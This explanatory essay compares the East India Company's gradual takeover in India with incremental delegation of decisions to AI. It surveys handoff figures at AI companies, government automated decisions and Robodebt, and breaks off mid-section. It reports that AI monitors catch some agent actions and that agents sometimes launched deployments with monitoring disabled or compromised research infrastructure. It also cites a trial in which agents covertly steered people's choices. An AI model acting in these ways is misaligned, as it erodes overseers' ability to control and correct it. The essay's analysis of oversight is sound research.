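# Gradual Delegation of Decisions to AI Compared with Colonial Encroachment

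## What is incremental encroachment, and how did it work in colonial India?

Incremental encroachment is the taking over of control in a society through many small steps, none of which seems worth resisting at the time. A well-documented example is the English East India Company, a London trading corporation that Elizabeth I chartered in 1600. It went to India to buy goods, but by 1858, when the British Crown took over its territories, it governed or supervised most of the subcontinent. Along the way, it had acquired trade privileges, tax administration and military command from rulers who continued to hold court. Some researchers now describe a similar path for artificial intelligence (AI), in which companies, governments and armed forces hand decisions to AI systems a few at a time, each for a sensible reason, until the people formally in charge decide little. Whether the comparison holds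 depends on what the Indian rulers signed away, what they received in return, and what they could no longer do afterwards.

### Trade: the grant of 1717

Around 1700, nobody in Delhi had much reason to fear the East India Company. In *The Hybrid Military Establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, Kaushik Roy (2011) describes it as a minor power in the seventeenth century that repeatedly lost its battles. The Company's problem was tolls. It bought its Bengal goods far inland, and the boats carrying them had to pass a series of customs posts. Local officers stopped the boats and demanded extra payment, often alleging that Company employees were moving private merchandise under the Company's name. Many employees did trade on their own account.

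In 1715 the Company sent an embassy to the Mughal court. It made little progress until its physician cured Emperor Farrukh Siyar of a serious illness, and in 1717 the emperor issued the decree that Banglapedia's *Farrukh Siyar's Farman* describes. The decree let the Company move goods through Bengal, Bihar and Orissa free of customs for a fixed 3,000 rupees a year, the same sum the governor of Bengal had accepted in 1651. An order from the chief minister let the heads of Company trading stations issue a pass, the *dastak*, that exempted goods from inspection at customs posts. The Company also received conditional use of the mint at Murshidabad and permission to acquire more villages around Calcutta.

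In the long run, the pass mattered more than the exemption because it let the Company itself certify which goods were exempt. The emperor gained a small, certain income and the goodwill of a useful customer. Bengal's officials could no longer check cargoes, and the treasury got no share of the Company's rapid growth in trade because the payment stayed fixed at 3,000 rupees. Murshid Quli Khan, the able governor of Bengal, objected at once to the villages and the mint. But the concession came from his own sovereign, so refusing openly would have meant a quarrel with Delhi over what looked like a customs matter. He and his officers instead delayed carrying it out, and the friction lasted for decades.

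### Revenue: the diwani of 1765

By the 1750s the Nawabs, or governors, of Bengal ruled almost independently of the emperor. Siraj-ud-daula, who became Nawab in 1756, told the Company to stop strengthening its forts, and took Calcutta when it refused. Robert Clive recaptured the town in January 1757. A treaty in February confirmed the free passage of goods under the Company's pass and added the right to fortify Calcutta and run a mint there (Aitchison, *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds*, the colonial government's own compilation). Clive then joined a plot among the Nawab's chief officers. Mir Jafar, the paymaster of the Nawab's army, helped the Company win at Plassey on 23 June 1757, and the Company made him Nawab.

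Mir Jafar soon looked for a counterweight to the Company. In 1759 he secretly encouraged the Dutch to send seven armed ships from Batavia. Clive got the frightened Nawab to sign an order telling the ships to leave. The Nawab's signature still had legal force, and the Company learned to use it against him when Clive attacked and captured all seven ships on the authority of that order.

A year later the Company replaced Mir Jafar, who could not meet his debts, with his son-in-law Mir Kasim. Mir Kasim ceded the districts of Burdwan, Midnapore and Chittagong to the Company, but then quarrelled with it over its employees' claim to move their private goods duty-free. This old dispute about the passes led to war in 1763. The Company restored Mir Jafar, and Mir Kasim fled up the Ganges to Awadh. The Nawab of Awadh and Emperor Shah Alam II took his side, and the Company beat their alliance at Buxar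 in 1764.

A treaty and a decree formally transferred government to the Company the following year. In February 1765, on succeeding his father Mir Jafar as Nawab, Najm-ud-daula signed a treaty that put Bengal's military defence entirely in the Company's hands and left daily government to a deputy whom the Nawab could not dismiss without the Company's consent. On 12 August, Shah Alam granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect revenue and administer civil justice, in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In the decree, he described the new tax administration as the reward of "our faithful servants and sincere well-wishers".

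In return, the emperor received 26 lakh rupees a year (a lakh is 100,000), guaranteed by the Company, and the districts of Kora and Allahabad, which were taken from Awadh. The Company kept the revenue left after his share and the cost of the Nawab's establishment, on the stated grounds that it had to maintain a large army to protect Bengal. Shah Alam had just been on the losing side of a war and could not collect Bengal's taxes himself, so refusing would have cost him 26 lakh a year and gained him nothing.

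The Nawab kept his title, his court, the police and the criminal courts, an arrangement that Kemme (2014), in *The History of European International Law from a Global Perspective*, calls double government. He also kept a stipend, which is a fair measure of how much his nominal authority mattered. Nominal authority is the formal right to decide, held by someone who no longer determines the outcome. In 1765 the stipend was 53.9 lakh, made up of 17.8 lakh for the household and 36.1 lakh for guards, horsemen and attendants, to support his dignity only. His brother, aged sixteen, signed for 41.9 lakh in 1766, and the next brother signed for 31.8 lakh in 1770. By 1770, nearly all of the reduction had come from the armed retinue, which lost 20 lakh while the household lost about 2. In 1772 the Company cut the total to 16 lakh. Aitchison writes that the office had become "merely a nominal one".

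In that same year, 1772, the Company stopped working through the Nawab's deputy and put its own officers in charge of the revenue. Historians disagree about when double government ended, and Kemme dates it as late as 1793, when the Nawab had to surrender his remaining functions. By either date, he had long since lost the means of governing. To regain his administration, he would have needed a treasury, troops to protect his collectors, and up-to-date knowledge of who owed what. Tirthankar Roy argues in *Constructing a colonial state* (2026) that even the Company repeatedly failed to gather information on Bengal's taxpayers, and that its land settlement of 1793 grew out of that struggle.

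### The army: Awadh, 1765 to 1856

Awadh, which the British spelt Oudh, lay between the Company's new provinces and the Maratha confederacy, its most serious rival in northern India. The Company could have kept Awadh after Buxar, but returned it to the Nawab, Shuja-ud-daula. The price was an indemnity of 50 lakh rupees, according to the British Library's catalogue entry for the *Treaty of Allahabad*, dated 16 August 1765. The two sides also made a defensive alliance, under which the Company would send troops if anyone attacked Awadh and the Nawab would pay for them.

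That clause developed into the subsidiary alliance, a treaty under which an Indian ruler paid for Company troops and gave up independent military and foreign policy. Rulers had good reasons to want one. In *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (2010), Tirthankar Roy describes a market for protection, in which rich but militarily weak states paid one armed power to defend them against worse ones. Afghans and Marathas had dominated that market in the 1750s. The Company entered it as a useful ally and a possible threat to any ruler who would not negotiate.

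The price went up at almost every renewal. In 1806 James Paull, a member of Parliament, listed the successive terms in a charge of misconduct against Lord Wellesley, the former Governor-General. Paull was partisan, but he quoted the treaties at length in the charge, which is printed in Hansard.

| Year | What Awadh agreed to pay | What the Company undertook |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | 2.1 lakh rupees a month for a brigade in its service | To demand no more "on any account" |
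| 1775 | 2.6 lakh a month | To request nothing new in the lifetime of Nawab Asaf-ud-daula |
| 1787 | 50 lakh a year, including several stipends | To charge no excess unless the Nawab asked for more troops, and to stay out of internal government |
| 1797 | Up to 5.5 lakh a year more | To supply two further regiments |
| 1798 | 76 lakh a year, including stipends | To keep at least 10,000 men in Awadh |

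The 1773 rate comes to about 25 lakh a year, so the bill roughly tripled in twenty-five years, although the later totals also cover items other than troops. The rise was not steady. In 1781 the Governor-General, Warren Hastings, agreed to take back extra troops that Awadh could not afford, and in 1787 his successor, Lord Cornwallis, wrote off part of the arrears, which evidently pleased the Nawab. Even so, Roy estimates that around 1790 Awadh was paying the Company about 74 per cent of its revenue for defence.

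A state in that position cannot keep much of an army, and the treaty of 1768 had already limited the number of the Nawab's troops. Basu (1943), in *Oudh and the East India Company, 1785-1801*, attributes the decay only partly to the Company. Asaf-ud-daula, who succeeded in 1775, took no interest in his soldiers, and his first chief minister disbanded much of the efficient force that Shuja-ud-daula had built. Basu concludes that Awadh's fate was inevitable, the natural outcome of a despotism in which the people had no share. That seems too strong, because a more diligent Nawab would have managed his regiments better but still had the same bill to pay.

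The succession then became part of the bargaining. When Asaf-ud-daula died in 1797, the Company first accepted Wazir Ali as Nawab. It then deposed him after an inquiry into his parentage and enthroned Asaf's brother Saadat Ali in January 1798. A month later Saadat Ali signed an agreement to pay the 76 lakh, plus 12 lakh for the expense of putting him on the throne.

Wellesley arrived that May and wanted to eliminate the Nawab's remaining army through reforms. His pretext was the danger of an Afghan invasion, which Basu says he exploited. Saadat Ali protested, offered to abdicate, and then withdrew the offer. In 1801 he faced an ultimatum to place the administration of Awadh under the Company or cede territory, and he ceded practically half the country. The title of the East India Company's *Treaty with the Nawaub Vizier Saadut Alee, 10th Nov. 1801* describes the exchange, a cession of land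 "in commutation of the subsidy now payable". The Nawab no longer had to pay the annual subsidy and kept his throne over the other half, but he lost the revenue he might have used to rebuild an army. Refusing would have meant defying the Company troops on his own soil, whom he and his predecessors had been paying for since the 1770s.

The remaining half of Awadh lasted another fifty-five years under rulers who later took the title of king. By about 1850 Sleeman, the British Resident at their court, was drafting plans for the country's government. In *Sexual and dynastic politics in Avadh*, Sleeman sets his proposal beside an account of the 1801 partition. In February 1856 the Governor-General, Lord Dalhousie, annexed the rest of Awadh, citing misgovernment. King Wajid Ali Shah refused to sign a treaty that would have left him a title and a pension, but he ordered no resistance. Awadh became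 a centre of the 1857 uprising, which the British put down.

### Bargains and battles

The Company took several of these steps by force or threat, and those steps were not gradual. Plassey and Buxar fall between the trade grant and the diwani, and a ruler who signs after losing a battle is hardly making a small concession. The Company obtained the treaty of February 1757 after surprising the Nawab's army, and the diwani and the Allahabad settlement after Buxar. Wellesley got half of Awadh by threatening its ruler, and Dalhousie took territory without a ruler's signature.

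Other steps were bargains. These included the grant of 1717 and Awadh's troop agreements of 1773 and 1787, though Awadh was bargaining with the power that had beaten it in 1764. Hyderabad is a clearer case because its ruler, according to Kemme, sought the Company's protection voluntarily. He accepted its troops and a Resident at his court in return for the defence of his borders and a personal annual payment. Mysore received similar terms in 1799 after its ruler, Tipu Sultan, died fighting the Company, so the same kind of treaty could follow either negotiation or conquest. Plassey, which the historian K. M. Panikkar called "a transaction, not a battle", involved both, since Mir Jafar bargained for the throne that Siraj-ud-daula lost.

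The battles determined who could make demands, but they do not explain why the Company, having won at Buxar, left both the emperor and the Nawab in place, took the revenue, and waited until 1772 to administer it openly. This incremental process is the part of the history that could apply to AI, where there has been no equivalent of Plassey. The Indian evidence for it is weaker than it first appears, because most of the large transfers followed a military defeat. Hyderabad is a better guide than Bengal to what bargaining can achieve without one.

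### How each step prepared the next

The East India Company took control one function at a time. It asked for a customs exemption, then for a tax office, then for the upkeep of a brigade, and it justified each request separately. Indian rulers kept their titles, which made each transfer look smaller than it was and gave the Company the legal cover it had used against the Dutch ships. The last Mughal emperor kept his title until the British dethroned him in 1858.

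Somebody local usually stood to gain, so a ruler who thought of refusing the Company's terms had to consider that people at his own court would accept them. Mir Kasim and Saadat Ali got thrones. Merchants and bankers from all over India moved to the European trading towns, and historians have argued that their interests were closer to the Company's than to the nobility's, although Roy warns that the two sides often distrusted each other deeply. The Bengal treaty of 1766 lists Jagat Seth, of the great banking family, among the managers of the Nawab's affairs.

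The loss of capacity was harder to see and to recover from. When a ruler handed over a function, he also gave up the staff who knew how to perform it and the income that paid them, so he was weaker when the next demand came. In 1773 Shuja-ud-daula had a serious army and was paying for extra help. In 1801 his son Saadat Ali was arguing over the remnants of that army with the East India Company, whose troops had replaced the rest.

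Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, studied the negotiations before the Third Mysore War and found that the Indian states which sided with the Company were not short-sighted. Their earlier paper, *Commitment and Conquest* (2009), argues that the Company's military strength did not provoke a coalition against it because its promises to Indian regimes were more credible than the promises those regimes made to one another. This claim is comparative, so it could hold even if the right-hand column of the Awadh treaties raises doubts about the Company's promises. Each ruler could judge correctly that the Company was a safer partner than his neighbour, and together those judgments could still lead to the Company's supremacy. Whether the Company intended that result is a separate dispute.

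### From the Company to AI

In the AI case, delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, either outright or in practice while a person formally approves it. A loan officer who signs whatever the credit model recommends has delegated the decision. A handover is the accumulated result of many delegations within one function, such as research, tax administration or the choice of military targets. The displaced party is the people or institution whose control over decisions shrinks during a handover. Like the Nawab of Bengal, they may keep nominal authority for years.

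In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue for the hypothesis that incremental progress in AI could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated seizure of power. Competition starts the process. A firm that lets AI systems choose its suppliers and investments decides faster, and eventually better, than a firm that insists on human review, so the cautious firm falls behind its competitor. Officials and governments face the same kind of pressure, and those who resist it are eventually replaced by those who do not, much as one Nawab was replaced by another.

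Losses in one area weaken the defences in the next. A state might want to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on influencing policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues add that people might not feel poorer for a long time. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth while their share in economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Both ideas rest on the claim that institutions have served people largely because they depended on people's participation.

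*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the hypothesis, observing that such gradual scenarios assume, explicitly or implicitly, that technical progress in AI continues uninterrupted. If progress stalled, organisations could still delegate a good deal to existing systems, but the further claim that machines will outcompete people in almost every social role would lose its main support.

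*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive and active loss of control. Passive loss of control happens when people delegate important decisions, out of competitive pressure or trust, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively. Active loss of control happens when AI systems act to avoid or oppose human oversight.

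Active and passive loss of control need different evidence. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties that would matter for active loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated that kind of loss "weakly plausible". They mean that supporting evidence exists but has significant limits, such as artificial test settings, not that the danger is small. Their review covers only systems from mid-2025 or earlier and does not address passive loss of control. People could hand over their decisions to AI completely without any system deceiving anyone, and tests for deception would not detect it.

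Awadh's history contains something like both passive loss of control and an active challenge. For about thirty years, its rulers paid others to defend them and lost the ability to defend themselves. Then Wellesley used their dependence against them. The main reason passive loss of control matters may be that it can leave people with few means of resisting if an active challenge ever comes.

Delegation to AI appears to differ from the Indian pattern in four ways. First, the Company had directors, governors and interests of its own, while a handover to AI may have no adversary intending it, unless the systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. Second, the Company took 139 years to go from the trade grant of 1717 to the annexation of Awadh, and AI is moving into comparable functions much faster. Third, no Nawab after Buxar could dismiss the Company's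 army, whereas people can seemingly switch an AI system off. Fourth, the people who lose control to AI also gain cheaper services and quicker work at each step, while Awadh's taxpayers mostly bore the expense.

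## How far have companies handed decisions to AI?

Delegation to AI is best measured at AI companies because they use their newest systems in their own AI research and development (R&D) and have started to publish figures about it. R&D here means writing the code that trains a model, running the training, testing the result and deciding whether to release it. Nearly all the figures come from two American companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies are reporting on themselves and mostly chose their own units of measurement.

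Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) gathered these figures for American policymakers in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive and dangerous behaviour, and they want governments to demand fuller disclosure. They divide the handover into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. The division matters because a company can hand over nearly all of the work and keep every important decision. A count of the code written by AI would be the same for an engineer who asks Claude for a program and then judges whether to use it as for one who uses whatever comes back, although the second has handed over the decision as well as the task.

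### Doing the work

AI agents now write most of the code at Anthropic. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between steps. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at the company at any one time. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code added to its shared codebase.

Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in August. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November the heaviest users' bills were $23,000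 a day.

These figures measure how much work AI does. An agent that runs all night on a bad idea adds to the total, and OpenAI calls the relationship between the amount of code and research progress uncertain.

Anthropic tried a more informative measure in September 2026. For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company rated its own R&D work on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The scale runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At level 4, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct the course and approve the output. Anthropic put more than 90 per cent of its work at level 3 or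 above. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. None of the work the company measured reached level 5.

Claude also did much of the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from them and sorted these into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

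The grader might accept an agent's tidy account of its own work, or miss small corrections that a researcher made and never wrote down, and both errors would raise the share. The trend in the share is probably more reliable than the share itself, provided Anthropic rated February in the same way. Even so, a scale with discrete levels can exaggerate a change. If many kinds of work sat just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised them all to level 4 at once.

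EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, only 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, though this was up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

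These rates are compatible with AI writing nine-tenths of the code at another company, because the two figures measure different things. An agent can write every line of a program while a person steps in three times to stop it going the wrong way. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September post involved at least one such intervention. So AI now writes most of the code while people still do a good deal of the steering, although the share of tasks that need no intervention has at least doubled since March.

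In the most thorough outside check, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up, mostly by helping researchers. METR judged that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

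Outsiders cannot retrace how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

### Reviewing the work

Almost all the public data on reviewing AI agents concerns monitoring for harmful behaviour rather than checking the quality of their work.

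Anthropic has two layers of automated monitoring. The first checks an agent's actions before they happen and can block them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that this layer had blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in the month. The second layer reads transcripts of what agents have done and flags about 100,000 a week. Further AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read roughly 50 of them.

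Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the number flagged. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags a week imply a total of between 50 million and 100 million transcripts. If people read 50 of those, they read between one in a million and one in two million. OpenAI's own reporting implies that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 agent coding sessions were escalated for review.

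Pistillo and colleagues summarise this as people reviewing less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity inside the companies. That upper limit is generous, since their estimate for Anthropic is at least a hundred times lower. But the summary overstates how little people review, because the figure counts only dedicated safety review, where staff look at cases that the monitors escalate. It leaves out a researcher who reads what her own agent produced and sends it back for correction, and that kind of reading is part of the definition of "AI leads". It would be more useful to know how much of this reading people do, and how carefully.

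The system may still work even if people review only a tiny share of transcripts. A tax office audits few returns but may catch most of the serious fraud if it picks them well, and fifty well-chosen transcripts could likewise reveal more than fifty thousand random ones. This depends on what the filters let through, and the evidence on that is poor. Apollo Research has tested both companies' automated monitors by planting faults in real agent transcripts and counting how many the monitors missed. Nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not evaluate its summarising and human review steps extensively. The American airport security agency has tested its screeners this way for years, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray images to see how often they notice.

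The automated monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI monitors its most advanced models in most but not all settings. OpenAI's agents have occasionally launched deployments with the monitoring disabled. Even when the monitoring works, stopping an agent can take longer than noticing the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

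Having AI systems check other AI systems somewhat resembles the *dastak*, the customs pass that the East India Company issued to let its own cargoes through without inspection. The checking system may share the blind spots of the system it checks, and the people who used to do the inspecting see only what reaches them. The resemblance is partial. Bengal's customs officers had no say over the Company's passes, whereas Anthropic's staff build the monitors, can change what they flag, and can read any transcript they like, although they would have to know which one to read.

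Ordinary quality review is also under strain, though nobody has measured the strain well. Anthropic has warned that its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. In Anthropic's research on its own software developers, some worried about losing deeper technical competence or becoming less able to supervise Claude's output, while others welcomed the chance to think at a higher level. If the worried developers are right, AI could take over review without any manager deciding that it should.

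### Deciding what to do

Pistillo and colleagues contradict themselves on how far companies have handed decisions to AI. In their summary, they treat the rise in the share of work led by Claude, from under 1 to 26 per cent, as evidence that companies are increasingly handing off important high-level decisions, such as those about safety assessments and deployment. In their detailed section, they call decision-making the least advanced of the three components. They write that people still set the higher-level direction of research and that senior staff, such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees, still make consequential go/no-go decisions.

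The detailed section is right because "AI leads" describes a level at which people still approve the output. In a footnote, Pistillo and colleagues draw a much smaller conclusion from the same definition, that people plausibly no longer have to make the granular decisions on the way to a goal. That is still real delegation, since someone who asks Claude to speed up a data pipeline no longer chooses the method or the order of the tests, and a few thousand such choices can shape a project. But letting an AI system decide whether a new model is safe to release would be a much larger delegation, and the 26 per cent figure provides no evidence about whether that happens.

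Two examples from Anthropic suggest that the boundary between human and AI decisions is moving. In one project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction. Another internal test compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up against the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As such results improve, a lab has less reason to make its researchers choose every step, particularly since people become the slowest part of the process as everything around them speeds up.

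OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction between January and August 2026. This is weaker evidence of human control than it appears, because approval for an expensive training run can take one word, so an agent could make many decisions without producing much text. The company also says its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and still decide whether to expand, halt or release a system. Fortune (2026) cited this statement as proof of how careful OpenAI was to stress human control. The statement carries some weight because OpenAI has used that power. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

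A harder problem is that a person can formally make the final decision without determining it. The Nawab's signature on the order against the Dutch ships was valid, for example, but the decision was not really his. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal and real authority in 1997, and Pistillo and colleagues cite them for the point that whoever prepares the options tends to get them ratified. They also cite a recent trial at Anthropic in which AI agents were covertly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. They do not mention how often people would have chosen it anyway, so we cannot tell how much of the 86 per cent was due to the agents. The trial is still relevant, because a safety committee would be in the same position if agents wrote all its briefing papers.

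Pistillo and colleagues suggest a good way to test whether people still make the big decisions. A company could, without warning, give the people who authorise those decisions deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents, and report how many they override. A committee would have real authority if it rejected nearly all of them, whatever share of the work AI had done, and only nominal authority if it routinely approved them. Until companies publish such results, the claim that people decide rests on the companies' descriptions of their own procedures.

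Those descriptions are incomplete too. Anthropic has said that it is considering requiring human review and approval of certain decisions as agents take on more R&D, but has not specified which decisions. Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of computing power, but not deciding to relax the monitoring of agents. That decision is arguably the most important, because Pistillo and colleagues worry most that misaligned agents could shape the systems that succeed them.

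Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that a system that designs its own successor is possible but not inevitable. Pistillo and colleagues go further, writing that the companies expect to complete the handover in 2027 or 2028. They define completion as AI developing its successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorisation. This misstates at least OpenAI's goal, which is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that "can work under human supervision". That supervision may turn out to be minimal, but OpenAI's plan to automate researchers does not call for removing the people who approve their work.

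### Other companies

Figures for companies outside the AI industry come mainly from AI companies' data on their customers, and it is even harder to tell tasks from decisions there. In September 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of traffic through its programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that 77 per cent of companies' use was automation rather than collaboration, and that companies often delegated the whole task.

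Much of this automation may be due to the channel, since firms use a programming interface to make software run without a person typing. The figure is also more than a year old, a long time in this field, and it doesn't show what the automated software does. A bank might use Claude to summarise loan applications for an officer, or to approve the loans. Both would count as automation, but only the second takes the decision away from the officer.

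In a newer project, Anthropic let outside research groups analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 with its Claude chatbot and Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The contracts gave Anthropic a say over the findings only on matters such as privacy, confidential information and accuracy. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, and presented this as a challenge to the idea that people give AI low-stakes work and keep important decisions for themselves.

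The result undercuts the first half of that idea, since it shows that people are willing to give AI work that matters. It does much less to undercut the second half, because delegating a consequential task is different from delegating a consequential decision. A manager who has Claude draft a redundancy plan has delegated a serious task, but she may still reject the plan. Finding out whether she had delegated the decision would require following her after the conversation to see how often she changed the plan and whether she could have written a different one.

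The sample also mixes employees with private users, and all of them had chosen Claude, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate for businesses in general. The AI companies' own practices are weak evidence of what other firms will do, because these companies have early access to the best systems, staff who know how those systems fail, and an unusual interest in showing that the systems work. A hospital or an insurer has less of all three, so it might delegate more slowly, or it might delegate at the same speed with fewer people able to notice a bad recommendation.

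## How far have governments handed administrative decisions to AI?

A government office normally needs legal permission to let software make a decision, and the person affected can usually appeal. Anthropic needs no such permission to let Claude design an experiment. The legal paperwork makes it fairly easy to find out who formally decides in a public office, though it is harder to find out who determines the outcome in practice.

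Governments have good reasons to want the software. Officials can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami's immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. Officials are also slow. *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) reports that about 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits, and suggests that AI could do the first review of the documents.

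### From sorting cases to issuing decisions

Governments hand over the least decision-making when they use AI for drafting and sorting. The assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian government's online portal, answers questions and guides people through public services. Kosovo Online's *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet* repeats the prime minister's claim that it had handled more than a million requests. People don't need a right to appeal its answers, although a wrong answer could make someone miss a deadline.

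Risk scores determine whom officials investigate. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to flag likely fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department says an official always makes the final decision. Its own analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities in whom the model selected. Claimants have no right to appeal the score itself and may never learn of it.

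European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a fraud score would count as a decision if officials nearly always acted on it. Britain has since loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most fully automated decisions, provided that people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

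Some software goes further and recommends an outcome. In January 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began WISeR, a six-year trial in six states. Private companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's coverage rules before it pays for them. A statute allows the trial by letting Medicare test new ways of paying for care. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal, and patients keep their usual rights of appeal. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they have little reason to encourage a clinician to disagree with a recommended refusal.

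Germany's tax offices let software issue tax assessments, though the software mostly follows fixed rules. Since 2017, German law has allowed assessments that no official has reviewed, unless something in the case calls for review. A taxpayer can get an official to review the return by writing in its free-text box, and has a month to object to the assessment. The law also requires the software that screens returns for risk to send a random sample to officials, who can then find the kinds of error it misses. For administrative decisions in general, German law permits full automation only where the office has no discretion.

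### Whether officials correct the software

Most of these safeguards depend on a person who is willing to disagree with the program. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

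A low rate of disagreement does not prove that clerks were rubber-stamping, because the advice may have been good. The more important question is whether officials disagree when the advice is wrong. The heads of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an American agency that funds scholarship, accept their expert council's recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time, though no computer is involved. One of them testified that they trust the peer review behind the recommendations, as McMahon (2026) records in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

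The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored the risk to a child, and for a time a software fault made it display some scores wrongly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had taken the calls and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information.

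Officials may not be especially deferential to machines, either. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. That is only mildly reassuring, because one algorithm can advise on every case in the country, and its mistakes don't average out as those of several hundred experts might.

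These findings suggest that officials can correct software if they have independent information and can disagree with it without much difficulty. Employers control both conditions. In Britain, immigration officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation from the Home Office's case-sorting tool, but not why they accept one, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024. Rejecting a recommendation therefore takes more work, which can discourage officials who have many cases to clear.

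### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simple automated rule, not AI in the modern sense.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records mostly showed annual totals. The welfare agency had long compared the two sets of records, and its officers looked into roughly 20,000 mismatches a year. Robodebt removed most of the officers from this process. The software divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and honestly claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing. The software would then calculate that she had been overpaid.

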